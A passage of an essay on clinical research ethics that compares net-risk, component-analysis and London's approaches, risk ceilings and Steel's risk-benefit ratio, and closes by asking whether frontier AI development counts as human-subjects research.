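The result depends on the comparator. If the participants lived somewhere without the standard drug, the new drug would carry no relative net risk and the total would fall to 0.1. Where the standard drug is available, the total would rise if the new drug interfered with other treatments. For example, if it weakened a heart medicine that many participants take, causing a loss of 0.2, that loss would be an indirect net risk and the total would be 0.8.

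Allocation matters too. If everyone has the biopsy and a coin toss decides who gets the new drug, the average net risk before the toss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. But half of the participants will get the new drug, and each of them will bear a net risk of 0.6. A board that looked only at the average would understate the risk to those participants.

Real boards don't know these balances exactly. If they did, there would be little reason to run the trial, so the figures represent best guesses made beforehand. The single unit is also a simplification, because serious harms aren't all equally serious. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, sort harms into seven levels, from negligible ones such as a bruise to catastrophic ones such as death. Several weeks in intensive care with full recovery are on the fourth level, the loss of a finger is on the fifth and paraplegia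 is on the sixth. They compare the likelihoods of harms only within a level, so a reviewer never has to decide how many lost fingers equal a death. However, a board choosing between a drug that causes more lost fingers and a drug that causes more deaths would still have to make some such judgment.

### Studies with no benefit to participants

The test matters most when participants have nothing to gain medically. Researchers usually first test a new drug in humans in a phase 1 trial, giving it to a small number of people to see how the body handles it and what dose is safe. The participants are often healthy volunteers, and some get only a single dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of the ethical concern about clinical research focuses on these trials.

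Suppose healthy volunteers take the new drug from the worked example, and it harms them as often as it harms patients. The risk is still 2, but the benefit is 0 because they have no illness for the drug to treat. The alternative is not taking the drug, which has a balance of 0. The net risk is therefore 2, four times the 0.5 for a patient who takes the new drug instead of the standard one.

Clinical equipoise doesn't help here, because experts don't disagree about whether a healthy person should take an untested drug for their health. Component analysis therefore has to classify the drug as non-therapeutic, so the board weighs its risk directly against the knowledge to be gained.

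The net-risk test separates benefits to participants from benefits to everyone else. A reviewer using it couldn't have called the TGN1412 trial favorable for the volunteers, as the British regulator did, because the volunteers had no disease for the drug to treat. The drug's promise for patients could have counted only as social value, and only after the reviewer had decided that the risk to the volunteers was low enough.

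The National Bioethics Advisory Commission wrote in the Federal Register that there should be a limit on the risk of procedures that offer participants no benefit, no matter how willing participants are or how much they are paid.

### The refutation of 2007

Weijer and Paul Miller replied in the same journal with *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007). They argue that any alternative to component analysis must do five things: protect research subjects, allow clinical research to proceed, explain how doctors may offer their patients places in trials, deal with studies that mix different interventions, and define standards for evaluating risks and benefits consistently. They conclude that the net-risk test does none of these and so isn't a viable alternative.

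The charge about protection has some basis. Clinical equipoise ensures that no patient gets a treatment that all the experts consider inferior. Under the net-risk test, a board can approve such a treatment if the shortfall is small and the study is valuable enough. But component analysis also had a gap. In the notes to a critique of Franklin Miller's wider views, Paul Miller and Weijer wrote that they were still working out when non-therapeutic risks count as reasonable, and were considering whether to add an upper limit for competent adults. Without that limit, a healthy adult had less definite protection than a patient. The net-risk test requires low net risks for both, and requires the board to check their total.

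The net-risk test seems unlikely to stop research from proceeding. A board will often find a net risk, since it will often think that one treatment is slightly better than another, but a net risk blocks a trial only if it is too high or the study isn't valuable enough. Component analysis is stricter when a trial tests a cheap drug that everybody agrees is a little less effective. That agreement means there is no equipoise, so the trial can't go ahead even if it would show a poor health system how to treat many more people.

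The most important demand is for an explanation of how doctors may enroll their patients, because it assumes that a doctor running a trial still owes each participant a doctor's full duty of care. Franklin Miller rejects this assumption. According to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, he and Brody proposed in 2003 that research should avoid excessive risks and that participants should understand that they are volunteering for an experiment, not getting personalized care. On this view, the doctor may enroll a patient because the risk is acceptable and the patient has agreed to it. The net-risk test fits this view well, but it doesn't derive the doctor's permission from the duty of care, and Weijer and Paul Miller can fairly complain about that.

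But component analysis can't fully derive it either. As London points out, no expert doubts that a research biopsy exposes the patient to risk for other people's benefit. If doctors may never act against a patient's medical interests, they may not take the biopsy or remove a kidney for donation. If they may do these things, the duty of care no longer determines how much risk is too much. London adds that economists and psychologists also run trials, and it would be odd if the same study with the same risks had to meet a different standard because a doctor ran it.

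The claim about mixed studies is the least convincing, because the 2007 test was designed for such studies and assesses each intervention before adding up the net risks. Weijer and Paul Miller would have a better case against the later seven-step version, in which one intervention's benefits can offset another's risks. They also fairly point out that Franklin Miller's own writing leaves terms such as "research procedures" undefined, so the people who wanted to abolish the sorting still used some of its language.

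The terms "sufficiently low" and "justified by social value" leave a great deal to the board's judgment, and boards need more guidance than that. In a survey of people who chaired American review boards, cited by Rid and colleagues, 23% thought that allergy skin testing posed minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over it and 27% more than that. Rid and colleagues developed a scale of harms to reduce this variation, but it came three years after Weijer and Paul Miller's refutation of the net-risk test. The criticism that the test lacked consistent standards was therefore fair when Weijer and Miller made it, but it applied equally to their own method, component analysis, which requires risks to be "reasonable in relation to the knowledge to be gained."

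### London's integrative approach

The philosopher Alex John London wants to keep equipoise but base it on what people owe one another as free and equal persons, instead of on what doctors owe patients. On this view, a study must not undermine any participant's standing as the equal of the other participants, or of the people it is meant to benefit.

This requires a way to compare people who want different things from life. London uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between personal and basic interests. People's *personal interests* depend on their own plans, and someone might reasonably put a hobby or a good cause ahead of perfect health. But everyone has a *basic interest* in having the abilities and freedoms needed to form, pursue and change a plan of life. A disabling illness threatens basic interests, while mild hay fever mostly doesn't.

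Research must then meet three conditions:

- **No unnecessary risk.** Researchers must cut risks to both kinds of interest to those needed for socially valuable information.
- **Special concern for basic interests.** If illness or injury threatens a participant's basic interests, the participant must get care that at least a reasonable minority of the relevant experts would consider the best available.
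- **Social consistency.** The total uncompensated risk to basic interests must be no greater than society accepts in similar public service, such as the work of volunteer firefighters.

The condition on care is a version of clinical equipoise, but London applies it to each person as well as to the study plan. A treatment is admissible for a particular patient if experts are divided or uncertain about whether something else would be better for that patient. Researchers could check this by asking an expert from each side about the patient before enrollment. Weijer and Paul Miller added the clinical judgment principle because they thought equipoise couldn't take account of individual patients, but London's version does.

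London's approach also explains a case that is hard to explain with component analysis. Suppose researchers test a new treatment for male baldness against a placebo, although effective treatments exist. Hardly anyone would object. On London's account, this is because going without treatment for baldness affects only personal interests, which people may choose to put aside for a good cause. Weijer and Paul Miller say instead that giving no treatment is consistent with competent care in such cases. Their explanation is weaker, because doctors recommend baldness treatments to patients who want them, just as they recommend treatments for dangerous diseases, and patients can refuse either kind.

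London's position on placebos for serious illness is less clear. In one passage, London requires that experts be divided or uncertain about whether the placebo would leave participants worse off than the alternatives. In another, London permits a placebo if no other feasible design can answer the question and researchers can reduce the risk to a level society accepts for other volunteers. A placebo that everyone agrees is slightly worse would fail the first standard but could pass the second, which is close to the net-risk test.

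### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose a board reviews the trial from the worked example. Much depends on whether the experts agree about the new drug's balance. They might all put it at 3, or half might put it at 4 and half at 2. In the second case, half the experts would prefer the new drug to the standard drug, which has a balance of 3.5, and half wouldn't. The board's best estimate for the new drug would be 3 in both cases.

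| Trial | Component analysis | Net-risk test | London's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that the new drug is slightly worse | Fails, as there is no equipoise | Passes if 0.6 is low enough and justified | Fails on the stricter reading |
| Experts are divided about the new drug | Drug can pass; board judges the biopsy separately | Passes if 0.6 is low enough and justified | Drug passes; social consistency limits the biopsy's risk |
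| Placebo for mild hay fever | Passes as competent care | Probably passes, as the relative net risk is small | Passes, as only personal interests are at stake |
| First trial in healthy volunteers | Board weighs the risk against the knowledge | All the risk is net and must be low and justified | Social consistency limits the risk |

The net-risk test is more sensitive to the size of the expected loss than component analysis and London's approach are, and less sensitive to disagreement among experts, so it can be stricter as well as more lenient. If the board's best estimate were that the new drug was worse by 5 instead of 0.5, but a reasonable minority of experts still preferred it, equipoise would exist and the drug could pass under the other two methods. The board might well reject it under the net-risk test.

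The same difference appears in adaptive trials. In some designs, researchers start by assigning equal shares of patients to each treatment, then shift the odds toward whichever is doing best. London defends this because the changing odds can represent the changing share of experts who favor each treatment, so every patient still gets something that a reasonable minority would recommend. Under the net-risk test, a patient who gets the treatment that is doing worse bears a relative net risk that grows as evidence accumulates and will at some point no longer be low.

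The best argument for the net-risk test is that harms of the same size should count equally. In the first row of the table, a patient loses 0.5 by getting the slightly worse drug. The same patient could also lose 0.5 from a riskier biopsy. Component analysis forbids giving the worse drug, however valuable the trial, but permits the biopsy if the knowledge is important enough. Critics of component analysis call this arbitrary. Weijer and Paul Miller reply that sick people are owed care. But, as London says, it isn't clear why this should rule out the worse drug and allow the biopsy, since the patient is equally sick in both cases.

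The net-risk test requires someone to estimate how much worse one treatment is than another, often with little evidence, and most members of a review board aren't specialists in the disease. They can much more easily find out whether the specialists disagree. When the specialists do disagree, a figure such as 0.5 may just be the average of two opinions, and a board that treats it as a measured loss is claiming to know the answer that the trial is supposed to provide.

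## How much net risk the value of knowledge can justify

The net-risk test sets two limits on the remaining net risk. The *individual risk ceiling* is the most net risk any one participant may bear, however much others would gain. *Proportionality* requires the study's social value to justify its net risks, even when they are below the ceiling.

A study can be unacceptable because it puts participants at too much risk or because its value doesn't justify even a small risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all research ethicists would reject a study that deliberately infected a few people with HIV, even if it might lead to a cure for AIDS. The possible benefit is enormous, so they must object to what the study does to those few people. Drawing a tube of blood from each of 50 volunteers to answer a question nobody cares about is wrong because the answer isn't valuable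 enough to justify even that tiny risk.

### The ceiling for consenting adults

Franklin Miller and Joffe point out in *Limits to research risks* that the Common Rule requires risks to be necessary and reasonable but sets no maximum for competent adults. The Nuremberg Code is also unclear, since its rule against deadly or disabling experiments doesn't state how likely the harm must be. The rule's possible exception for physicians who are also subjects alludes to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in Cuba.

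At the turn of the twentieth century, Reed's team exposed 33 volunteers, including members of the team, to mosquitoes and injected them with patients' blood to find out how yellow fever spread. The disease killed an estimated 10–60% of the people who caught it, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Several volunteers fell ill, and one investigator who had experimented on himself died. Miller and Joffe think that risks like these might be acceptable even now in a public-health emergency, partly because only the added risk counts and people living in Cuba already faced the disease.

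Writers who want a definite limit on risk usually compare research with another activity in which people accept risks for others. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, reviews the main comparisons. London suggests volunteer firefighting but isn't sure it is close enough to research. Shah and colleagues, assessing a possible trial that would infect volunteers with the Zika virus, compared it with other phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers. Those trials were extremely safe, so the comparison could hardly justify any significant risk.

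Miller and Joffe prefer to compare research with organ donation by living people. Like a research participant, a donor undergoes a procedure for someone else's benefit and has to trust an expert to do it safely. Healthy people who donate a kidney, or part of a lung or liver, have a roughly 0.03% to 0.5% chance of dying from the operation. Should research be allowed to carry as much risk?

Miller and Joffe test this with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers ask healthy people to give up a kidney for laboratory work on keeping donated organs usable for longer. The operation carries the same risks as ordinary donation, and we ignore that a patient could have used the kidney. Miller and Joffe still doubt that any such study could justify the operation, because a transplant will very probably save or improve somebody's life, while a single experiment has an unknown chance of contributing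 to better treatment.

This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns the size and likelihood of the benefit, so it is a point about proportionality. It would lose its force if the study were very likely to save thousands of people. Miller and Joffe accept this and conclude that none of their considerations implies an absolute limit. They also mention public trust, which suffered after the TGN1412 trial and after the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene-transfer trial and Ellen Roche in an asthma study. Protecting that trust is a practical reason to avoid serious injuries, but it can't show how much risk is wrong in itself, since public reaction depends on whether people hear about a study and what they think of it.

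Steel objects to the whole method of comparison because the risk people run in an acceptable activity isn't the most they could acceptably run. Recreational cycling injures about 1.1 in every 1,000 cyclists a year, and basketball about 1.3 in every 1,000 players. Nobody thinks cycling would become wrong if its rate rose to 1.3, and this would be just as true if basketball had never existed. Likewise, kidney donation wouldn't become immoral if hospital infections became slightly more common. Using an activity's current risk as a ceiling will therefore forbid some acceptable research, and patients will go without the treatments it might have produced.

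Steel also questions which similarities should matter. London excludes extreme sports as a comparison because people enjoy them. Combined with a ceiling on risk, this exclusion seems to imply that someone may parachute off a cliff for fun but not to bring lifesaving care to a person stranded at the bottom.

The first objection seems right about comparisons with actual risks. If living donation is acceptable at a 0.03% risk of death, and if it really resembles research, then research with that risk is also acceptable. This doesn't show whether a study with twice the risk would be acceptable. London's principle avoids part of the problem because it refers to the risks that society *permits* in similar activities. But we can't learn from injury statistics how dangerous firefighting would have to become before society stopped accepting volunteers. Steel doesn't offer a better method, and allows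 that comparisons "may be the only game in town" for setting the ceiling.

Some philosophers reject a ceiling on net risk. Chappell (2021), in *'Risky Research' Redux*, holds that if participants give informed consent, the social value of the information only has to outweigh the risk. Chappell argues that public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives, and that these values usually cause trouble only when they conflict. Here both support allowing the study, since the volunteer wants to take part and the study does more good than harm. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* adds that Kantian ethics, which people often invoke to protect research subjects, doesn't clearly support a ceiling either. A ceiling forces a choice on adults for their own benefit, which many modern Kantians object to.

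Defenders of a ceiling on risk can reply that a rule has to cover everyone who might sign up, including people who have misunderstood the study or misjudged what they want. Very few people lose anything important if they can't volunteer for an experiment with a 50% chance of killing them, while someone who volunteers by mistake could die. This is a decent argument for having some ceiling. It is weaker for moderate risks, where more people have well-considered reasons to accept and a mistake does less harm, so it doesn't settle where the ceiling should be.

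### People who cannot consent

The limits are much stricter for people who can't consent, such as young children, because they can't choose to take a risk for the sake of future patients. Wendler quotes German guidelines from 1931 that prohibited research on children if it "in any way endangers the child." But a complete ban on such research would rule out, for example, most early studies of what dose of a medicine to try in children.

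The US rules on research with children, a separate part of the same regulation as the Common Rule, start from *minimal risk*. Under the federal definition, quoted in the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a study is minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort expected from it are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. For these studies, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires adequate arrangements for getting the children's assent and their parents' permission.

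A procedure with no prospect of direct benefit may go somewhat beyond minimal risk under the conditions in eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*:

- The risk is only a "minor increase over minimal risk."
- The experience is reasonably similar to what the children already go through, or can expect to, in their medical, dental, psychological, social or educational situations.
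- The procedure is likely to produce general knowledge about the children's own disorder or condition, and this knowledge is vital to understanding or relieving it.
- There are adequate provisions for assent and permission.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) normally requires both parents' permission for such a study. It also provides a separate route for research that fits none of the ordinary categories but might help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare.

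The third condition makes the ceiling depend slightly on what the study could discover. Many Americans seem to agree. Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies* describes a survey of 1,658 US adults by Wendler and colleagues, in which 84.5% said it can be appropriate to expose children to risk for other people's benefit. A smaller majority, 60.9%, accepted somewhat higher risks for a greater benefit, such as a possible cure for cancer. About half supported trials with more serious risks, including a 1% chance of death for children who already had short life expectancies, if the trials could lead to treatments that extend future patients' lives, but only a quarter would have enrolled their own child.

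If minimal risk means the risk of routine examinations, the standard allows very little risk and changes as medicine does. Wendler notes that the only invasive examination recommended for healthy American children was a heel prick at birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that as ordinary medicine became safer, research procedures that doctors no longer used would become unacceptable, even though their risks hadn't changed.

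If minimal risk means the risk of daily life, a board has to decide whose daily life to use. Children in a war zone face grave risks every day, but that doesn't justify letting researchers add more. South Africa's Medical Research Council therefore specified daily life in a stable society, and Wendler uses the risks that average healthy children face. Even these include a small chance of death, for instance in a car crash. Parents accept the risk of the school bus because their children get an education, while a study may offer the child no benefit. The risks of research also add to those of daily life. A family that drives to a research clinic may still drive to the mall afterwards, so the child takes two trips instead of one. With enough minimal-risk studies, some children will die. Steel's objection to comparisons for adults applies here too, because children's exposure to a risk doesn't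 show that it is the right limit for research.

### The ideal social arbiter

A board that is satisfied with the risk to each participant still has to decide whether the study's social value justifies its risks. Rid and Wendler proposed the most developed test for this, which Steel calls the *ideal social arbiter* test. The board imagines a judge who is fully informed and impartial, gives every claim fair consideration and treats like cases alike. The risks are justified if this judge would endorse the study, but not if the judge would oppose it or be indifferent.

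Steel grants that this rules out some bad reasoning. For example, a board couldn't use a member's history of cancer to justify accepting a risk in a cancer trial that it would reject in an equally valuable malaria trial. But the test doesn't specify what the arbiter cares about or how the arbiter compares a participant's risk with a patient's benefit. Two members who disagree about a study can both believe the arbiter would side with them, and the test gives them no way to find out who is right.

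On a more charitable reading, the arbiter is a way to help reviewers sharpen their intuitions. Steel doubts that those intuitions are good enough. In ordinary life, a one-in-10,000 chance and a one-in-10-trillion chance both feel like zero, and treating them alike rarely does harm. But if a laboratory proposes to modify a virus in a way that might start a pandemic, the difference matters a great deal.

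### Steel's ratio

Steel's article, published in June 2026, proposes that reviewers take the phrase "risk-benefit ratio" literally. For simplicity, it counts only effects on health, adds up the effects on different people and multiplies each effect by its probability. The ratio is then:

**(probability × size of harm, summed over participants) ÷ (probability × size of benefit, summed over everyone else)**

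All the quantities are net. The test subtracts a participant's possible benefits from the risks to that participant, and any harm to bystanders (people outside the study whom it puts at risk) from the value of the knowledge. Researchers must also have minimized the risks already.

In the invented trial with a new drug and a research biopsy, 1,000 people who got both would suffer about six additional serious harms compared with ordinary care. Suppose the trial has a 10% chance of changing how doctors treat 100,000 future patients, and the change would prevent one serious harm per 1,000 patients. The change would prevent 100 harms, so the expected benefit is 100 × 0.1 = 10 harms prevented. The ratio of added harms to expected harms prevented is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. With a 5% chance of changing treatment, the ratio would be 1.2.

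Steel sets the threshold at 1. Above that, a study is expected to do more harm than good, and few people want to take risks for such a study. Steel argues that a study should pass even if it does only slightly more good than harm, because turning away informed adults who want to accept a moderate risk to do a greater good overrides their choice and makes the outcome worse. Chappell calls this "anti-beneficent paternalism."

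People may want to join a study with such a small expected payoff only because they overestimate its value. To address this worry, Steel wants researchers to give volunteers the best available estimates, which would deter some of them. But people often have several reasons for helping. In a survey of people who had volunteered for COVID-19 trials, 95.9% put helping others and potentially saving lives among their top three reasons, and some also mentioned curiosity about the disease (8.9%) or payment (4.1%). People who give a kidney to a stranger often value the gift as part of the life they want to lead, even if a donation to an effective charity might do more good for less trouble.

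Steel calls a fixed threshold like this *internal proportionality*. *External proportionality* compares a study with other studies, so a study whose benefits are four times its risks might fail if similar studies offer benefits eight times their risks. Steel thinks that both matter but that review boards should apply only the internal kind. A volunteer whose mother had dementia may prefer a dementia study to a more productive one on heart disease, and a foundation that raised money for a rare disease may be obliged to spend it on that disease. Boards also see one proposal at a time, and they can reject it but can't order someone to run a better study instead. Large funders can compare many proposals and fund the best ones, so Steel would leave most of the external comparison to them.

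This division of labor makes sense as long as funders ask whether the same risks could produce more knowledge elsewhere. If a company pays for its own research, there may be nobody else in a position to ask this.

### The COVID-19 calculation

Steel applies the ratio to challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, often to test a vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some scientists and ethicists proposed such trials to speed up vaccine development. Critics replied that the trials probably wouldn't do so and therefore didn't have enough social value.

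A COVID-19 challenge trial in England had 36 participants. One estimate put the risk of death for a young, healthy volunteer at 0.0025%. At that risk, the expected number of deaths among participants is 36 × 0.000025 = 0.0009.

The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. Cutting these by 2% would have prevented 300,000 deaths. If an early trial had one chance in 300 million of achieving this, which is about the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot, it would have prevented 0.001 deaths in expectation. The ratio would be 0.0009 ÷ 0.001 = 0.9, which is just low enough.

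A much stricter threshold makes little difference. If benefits had to be 50 times the risks, the maximum risk-to-benefit ratio would be 0.02. A one-in-30-million chance of cutting the deaths by 10% would prevent 0.05 deaths in expectation, and the ratio would be 0.018, still within the limit.

The calculation uses a death toll that nobody knew in advance, but this doesn't affect the conclusion much. COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people when Evans (2020) discussed these trials in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that July. If a board had expected only another 500,000 deaths, a 2% reduction would have saved 10,000 lives, and a chance of about one in 11 million would have been enough.

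Evans raises a more serious objection, that a challenge trial has social value only if there is some expectation, not just a possibility, that it will lead to vaccines reaching people quickly. If this means that every study needs some minimum chance of success, whatever the stakes, Steel has the better case, because a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million lives is surely worth a very small risk to 36 willing people. But Evans is right if the point is that researchers should be able to explain how their results would get vaccines to people sooner. Without such an explanation, a probability estimate of one in 300 million has no basis.

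*Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* uses a similar calculation, estimating a trial's social value from the burden of tuberculosis and the probability that the trial helps to reduce it. It treats a favorable ratio as necessary but not sufficient for an ethical trial.

### Two objections

The first objection is that adding up harms and benefits across people is utilitarian. Steel replies that utilitarians think only the amounts of benefit and harm matter, while the ratio is just one requirement among several. A board can use the ratio and still require consent and a limit on each participant's risk.

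This answers the charge that the ratio commits anyone to utilitarianism, but adding up harms across people raises a narrower worry. Suppose a trial has 10,000 participants, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so one death is expected. The result would spare a very large number of people one day of hay fever. Unless a death is infinitely worse than a day of hay fever, sparing enough people will bring the ratio below 1. The ceiling on individual risk may not help, because each participant's risk is fairly low. Yet many people think that no number of days of hay fever could justify the death. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler's seven-level scale avoids such sums, but a literal ratio requires a single unit for all harms. The COVID-19 example avoids the difficulty because it has deaths on both sides.

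The other objection is that almost no study would fail the test. Steel mostly accepts this for sound research on common and serious diseases, where a few dozen or a few thousand participants bear the risk and millions of people might benefit. Studies of rare diseases, or of how to improve care in one small health system, can justify less risk because fewer people might benefit. Suppose 20 healthy volunteers each take a one-in-1,000 risk of death to test a drug that could save five people at most. The expected number of deaths is 0.02, so the trial passes only if its chance of success is better than one in 250, which is far higher than the odds of winning a lottery but still a low bar.

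Steel argues that an easy test isn't necessarily a bad one. If computer simulations and artificial organs made trials much safer, nearly all of them might become proportionate, and that wouldn't be a reason to raise the standard until enough of them failed again. The world's population has also roughly doubled since the Belmont Report, and so has the number of people who might benefit from research. If proportionality is hard to meet now, it might have been almost impossible to meet then, which seems implausible.

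This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but it changes which rules protect participants. If, as Steel concludes, boards should only rarely need to focus on internal proportionality, most of the protection has to come from minimizing risk, from consent and from the ceiling on risk. Quigley (2024) considers the objections to COVID-19 challenge trials in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?* and reaches a compatible conclusion, that the crucial question is how much harm research subjects may take on. But the usual way of setting the ceiling is the method of comparison that Steel criticizes.

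### What the ratio assumes

Steel's argument applies to competent adults who have given informed consent. This limit matters most for the threshold of 1, because the objection to paternalism applies only if the board would override someone's choice. If the people at risk never agreed to the risk, stopping the study overrides no such choice. They might still have to accept the risk for some other reason, but Steel's argument doesn't include one.

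Steel also assumes that the individual risk ceiling holds. The ratio alone would allow a study that was certain to kill its participants if it were expected to save enough other people.

Finally, Steel assumes that the study offers society a net benefit. A study with a net risk to society shouldn't be run, so there is no need to calculate its ratio. The net benefit is easy to check when a trial has a good chance of success, but very hard when the chance is one in 300 million. Suppose the COVID-19 trial also had one chance in 150 million of going so badly that people lost confidence in vaccines and 300,000 more died. The expected loss would be 0.002 deaths, twice the expected gain of 0.001, and the trial shouldn't go ahead. No board could tell which of those two chances was larger. The trial's supporters would need evidence that it was more likely to help the public than to hurt it. The size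 of the pandemic can't provide that evidence, because a larger pandemic increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

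## Whether AI development counts as research

Under the Common Rule, a review board has authority over an AI project only if the project is research, involves human subjects and has a link to the federal government. Most of what frontier developers do fails at least one of these conditions.

### The legal definitions

The HHS rule defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include development and testing, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." An activity can meet this definition even if the organization running it calls it something else. But the rule excludes some activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and authorized operations in support of national security.

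A training run is systematic, and developers often publish general findings from their runs. But a run's main product is a model the company can sell, and the company could argue that it only wants to know whether that particular model works. That argument is stronger for a routine update than for a run meant to show how abilities grow with scale.

The definition of a human subject excludes more of AI development. A human subject is a living individual *about whom* an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and studies it, or obtains or uses identifiable private information. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes. Training data contain a lot about people, but much of it was never private, and the rule exempts later research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Chat logs are a closer case, because people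 ask chatbots about their illnesses and can reasonably expect the company not to publish what they type. A researcher who studies identifiable logs may well be studying human subjects.

This definition doesn't mention risk. Someone who fills in a harmless questionnaire for a study is a human subject, even if the rule exempts the study. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients aren't human subjects, because the developer wasn't collecting information about them.

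The requirement of federal involvement excludes most of the remaining AI development. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply when a company trains a model with its own money for its own purposes. Kristen Greene, a social scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, points out that private companies can decide for themselves whether to follow principles like those in the Belmont report. In 2024 Greene and colleagues proposed applying the Belmont principles to all research that includes human subjects, but they wanted companies to do this voluntarily. In *We need a Belmont report for AI*, Patton (2025) argues that the original report mattered because it had the force of law, and that AI needs an equivalent.

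Even federally funded projects can be hard to classify. *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) summarizes a workshop on this problem held by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rule. One speaker, Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech, described several versions of a study on how television affects eating. Giving people one meal in front of a television and one without is plainly research on human subjects. If investigators instead use old data with the names removed to train an algorithm that predicts how much people eat, they may say they have no human subjects and are just training an algorithm. If they start with identifiable data and remove the names themselves, they may say the study isn't "about" anyone. Jenkins suspected that review boards don't treat this last case consistently.

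Removing names may not protect people much. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs review boards at a Boston hospital group, told the workshop that AI can identify people again by matching patterns across separate datasets. If so, more AI projects should count as research on human subjects than boards have assumed.

### Raters and test participants

Frontier developers run some studies that fit the definitions well. They may ask people to talk to a model and then measure whether their opinions change, or give two groups a task and let only one use the model. The researchers interact with these people and study how they respond, as psychologists do. The rule would cover such a study if it had federal support, though the study might qualify for an exemption, such as the one for certain brief, harmless and painless interventions with adults who have agreed to them.

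It is less clear whether paid raters are human subjects. Developers employ many people to label data or choose the better of two answers, then use these choices to train models. Raters could be seen as supplying information about the answers, like a laboratory technician reading an instrument, or about their own preferences. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) reports that a checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics treats such workers as distinct from human subjects. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, favors including them because review could reduce needless harm to people who, for instance, read disturbing material all day.

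AI researchers often don't report ethical review even when the people involved are clearly participants. McKee used a language model to go through papers from NeurIPS and AAAI between 2021 and 2023. About 9% had collected new data from people. Of these papers, 25.8% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported consent. The share reporting review was 53.6% at NeurIPS but only 9.9% at AAAI. Some authors may have had a review and not mentioned it, so these figures are a lower bound. McKee adds that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which could deter them from reporting harm.

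The legal definitions therefore fit a 50-person study of a chatbot much better than they fit the chatbot's release to 100 million people. They are a reasonable way to protect people from researchers who collect information about them, but they don't reliably identify which activities are dangerous.

### Research, practice and radically new procedures

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects distinguished research from practice, a distinction with both an ethical and a legal purpose. Practice consists of interventions designed solely to help a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and aims at general knowledge, usually under a formal protocol with a stated objective and procedures for reaching it. Any activity with an element of research should undergo review.

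A frontier release fits neither category. It usually has no protocol with a hypothesis, but the developer isn't acting solely for the good of each user either. The developer also wants revenue, and its release affects people who aren't its clients.

The Commission considered a similar problem in medicine and concluded that a surgeon who tries something new isn't automatically doing research, because a procedure can be "experimental" in the sense of untested without being part of a study. But it said that "radically new procedures" should be formally studied early on to find out whether they are safe and effective, and it made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this.

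A frontier release that makes only minor updates to an existing model probably isn't radically new in the Commission's sense. A model that can do things no earlier model could do is a better candidate, and the Commission's reason applies to it, since people need to know whether it is safe before they rely on it. But the Commission was writing about what clinicians do to patients. In a footnote, it specifically declined to make policy on social experimentation, which it thought might raise very different problems, and left the subject to a successor body. Anyone who uses its reasoning to criticize AI companies therefore does so without the Commission's authority.

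The Commission worried that the surgeon's new procedure might spread through ordinary practice without anyone studying it properly. Applied to AI, this reasoning means that developers should turn their releases into better research, whether or not the releases already count as research. This differs from critics' usual complaint that AI companies are doing research on the public without permission.

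### The case for the research standard

The case for judging frontier development by the standards of research can be put as an argument:

1. Before a developer releases a frontier model, nobody can reliably predict all its effects on people.
2. The developer finds out some of these effects by exposing people to the model.
3. Anyone who exposes people to risk in order to learn must limit the risk to what the learning requires, and must justify the risk that remains.
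4. So frontier developers must meet these requirements.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) explains why laboratory tests leave so much unknown. A standard test may cover only the abilities its designers thought of. Good results may not carry over to a school or an office, and a test labeled "fairness" may not measure fairness. Testing a model alone cannot show how it will affect employment. Mollen accepts that these problems affect other technologies too, but thinks they are worse for large language models, which are hard to inspect and may gain abilities that smaller versions lacked.

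The second premise is also true, but ambiguous. Nearly every business learns from its customers. A restaurant may find out that a dish is too salty by serving it, but nobody calls the diners research subjects. The third premise is about people who impose risk *in order to* learn, so the conclusion doesn't follow if a developer releases a model to make money and learns from the release as a side effect.

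One could reply that this difference in purpose shouldn't matter to the person at risk, and that making money is a worse excuse than seeking knowledge. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. If purpose doesn't matter, developers must justify the risk because they impose it, whether or not they learn anything. The rules of research are then just an unusually detailed guide to a more general duty.

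People who make the argument define "research" differently. Mollen uses one of the narrowest definitions, considering only *real-world research*, in which someone tests a system in the kind of setting where people will use it, and setting aside the idea that a new technology is itself an experiment. For example, a New York City schools program tested whether language models could help with lesson planning. The argument applies fairly easily to such tests because they are clearly intended to learn something. Mollen worries that people may not know about a test, or may be unable to avoid it if it takes place at work or in a government office. The EU's AI Act regulates some tests of this kind, but in general companies face far fewer ethical requirements than universities do.

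Even better research rules might not fit AI development. In the dissertation *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that testing technology in public requires ethical oversight that existing norms can't fully provide. A company testing self-driving cars on a public road can't get consent from every pedestrian or let each of them withdraw. Closing the road would avoid this problem, but the cars would no longer be tested in public.

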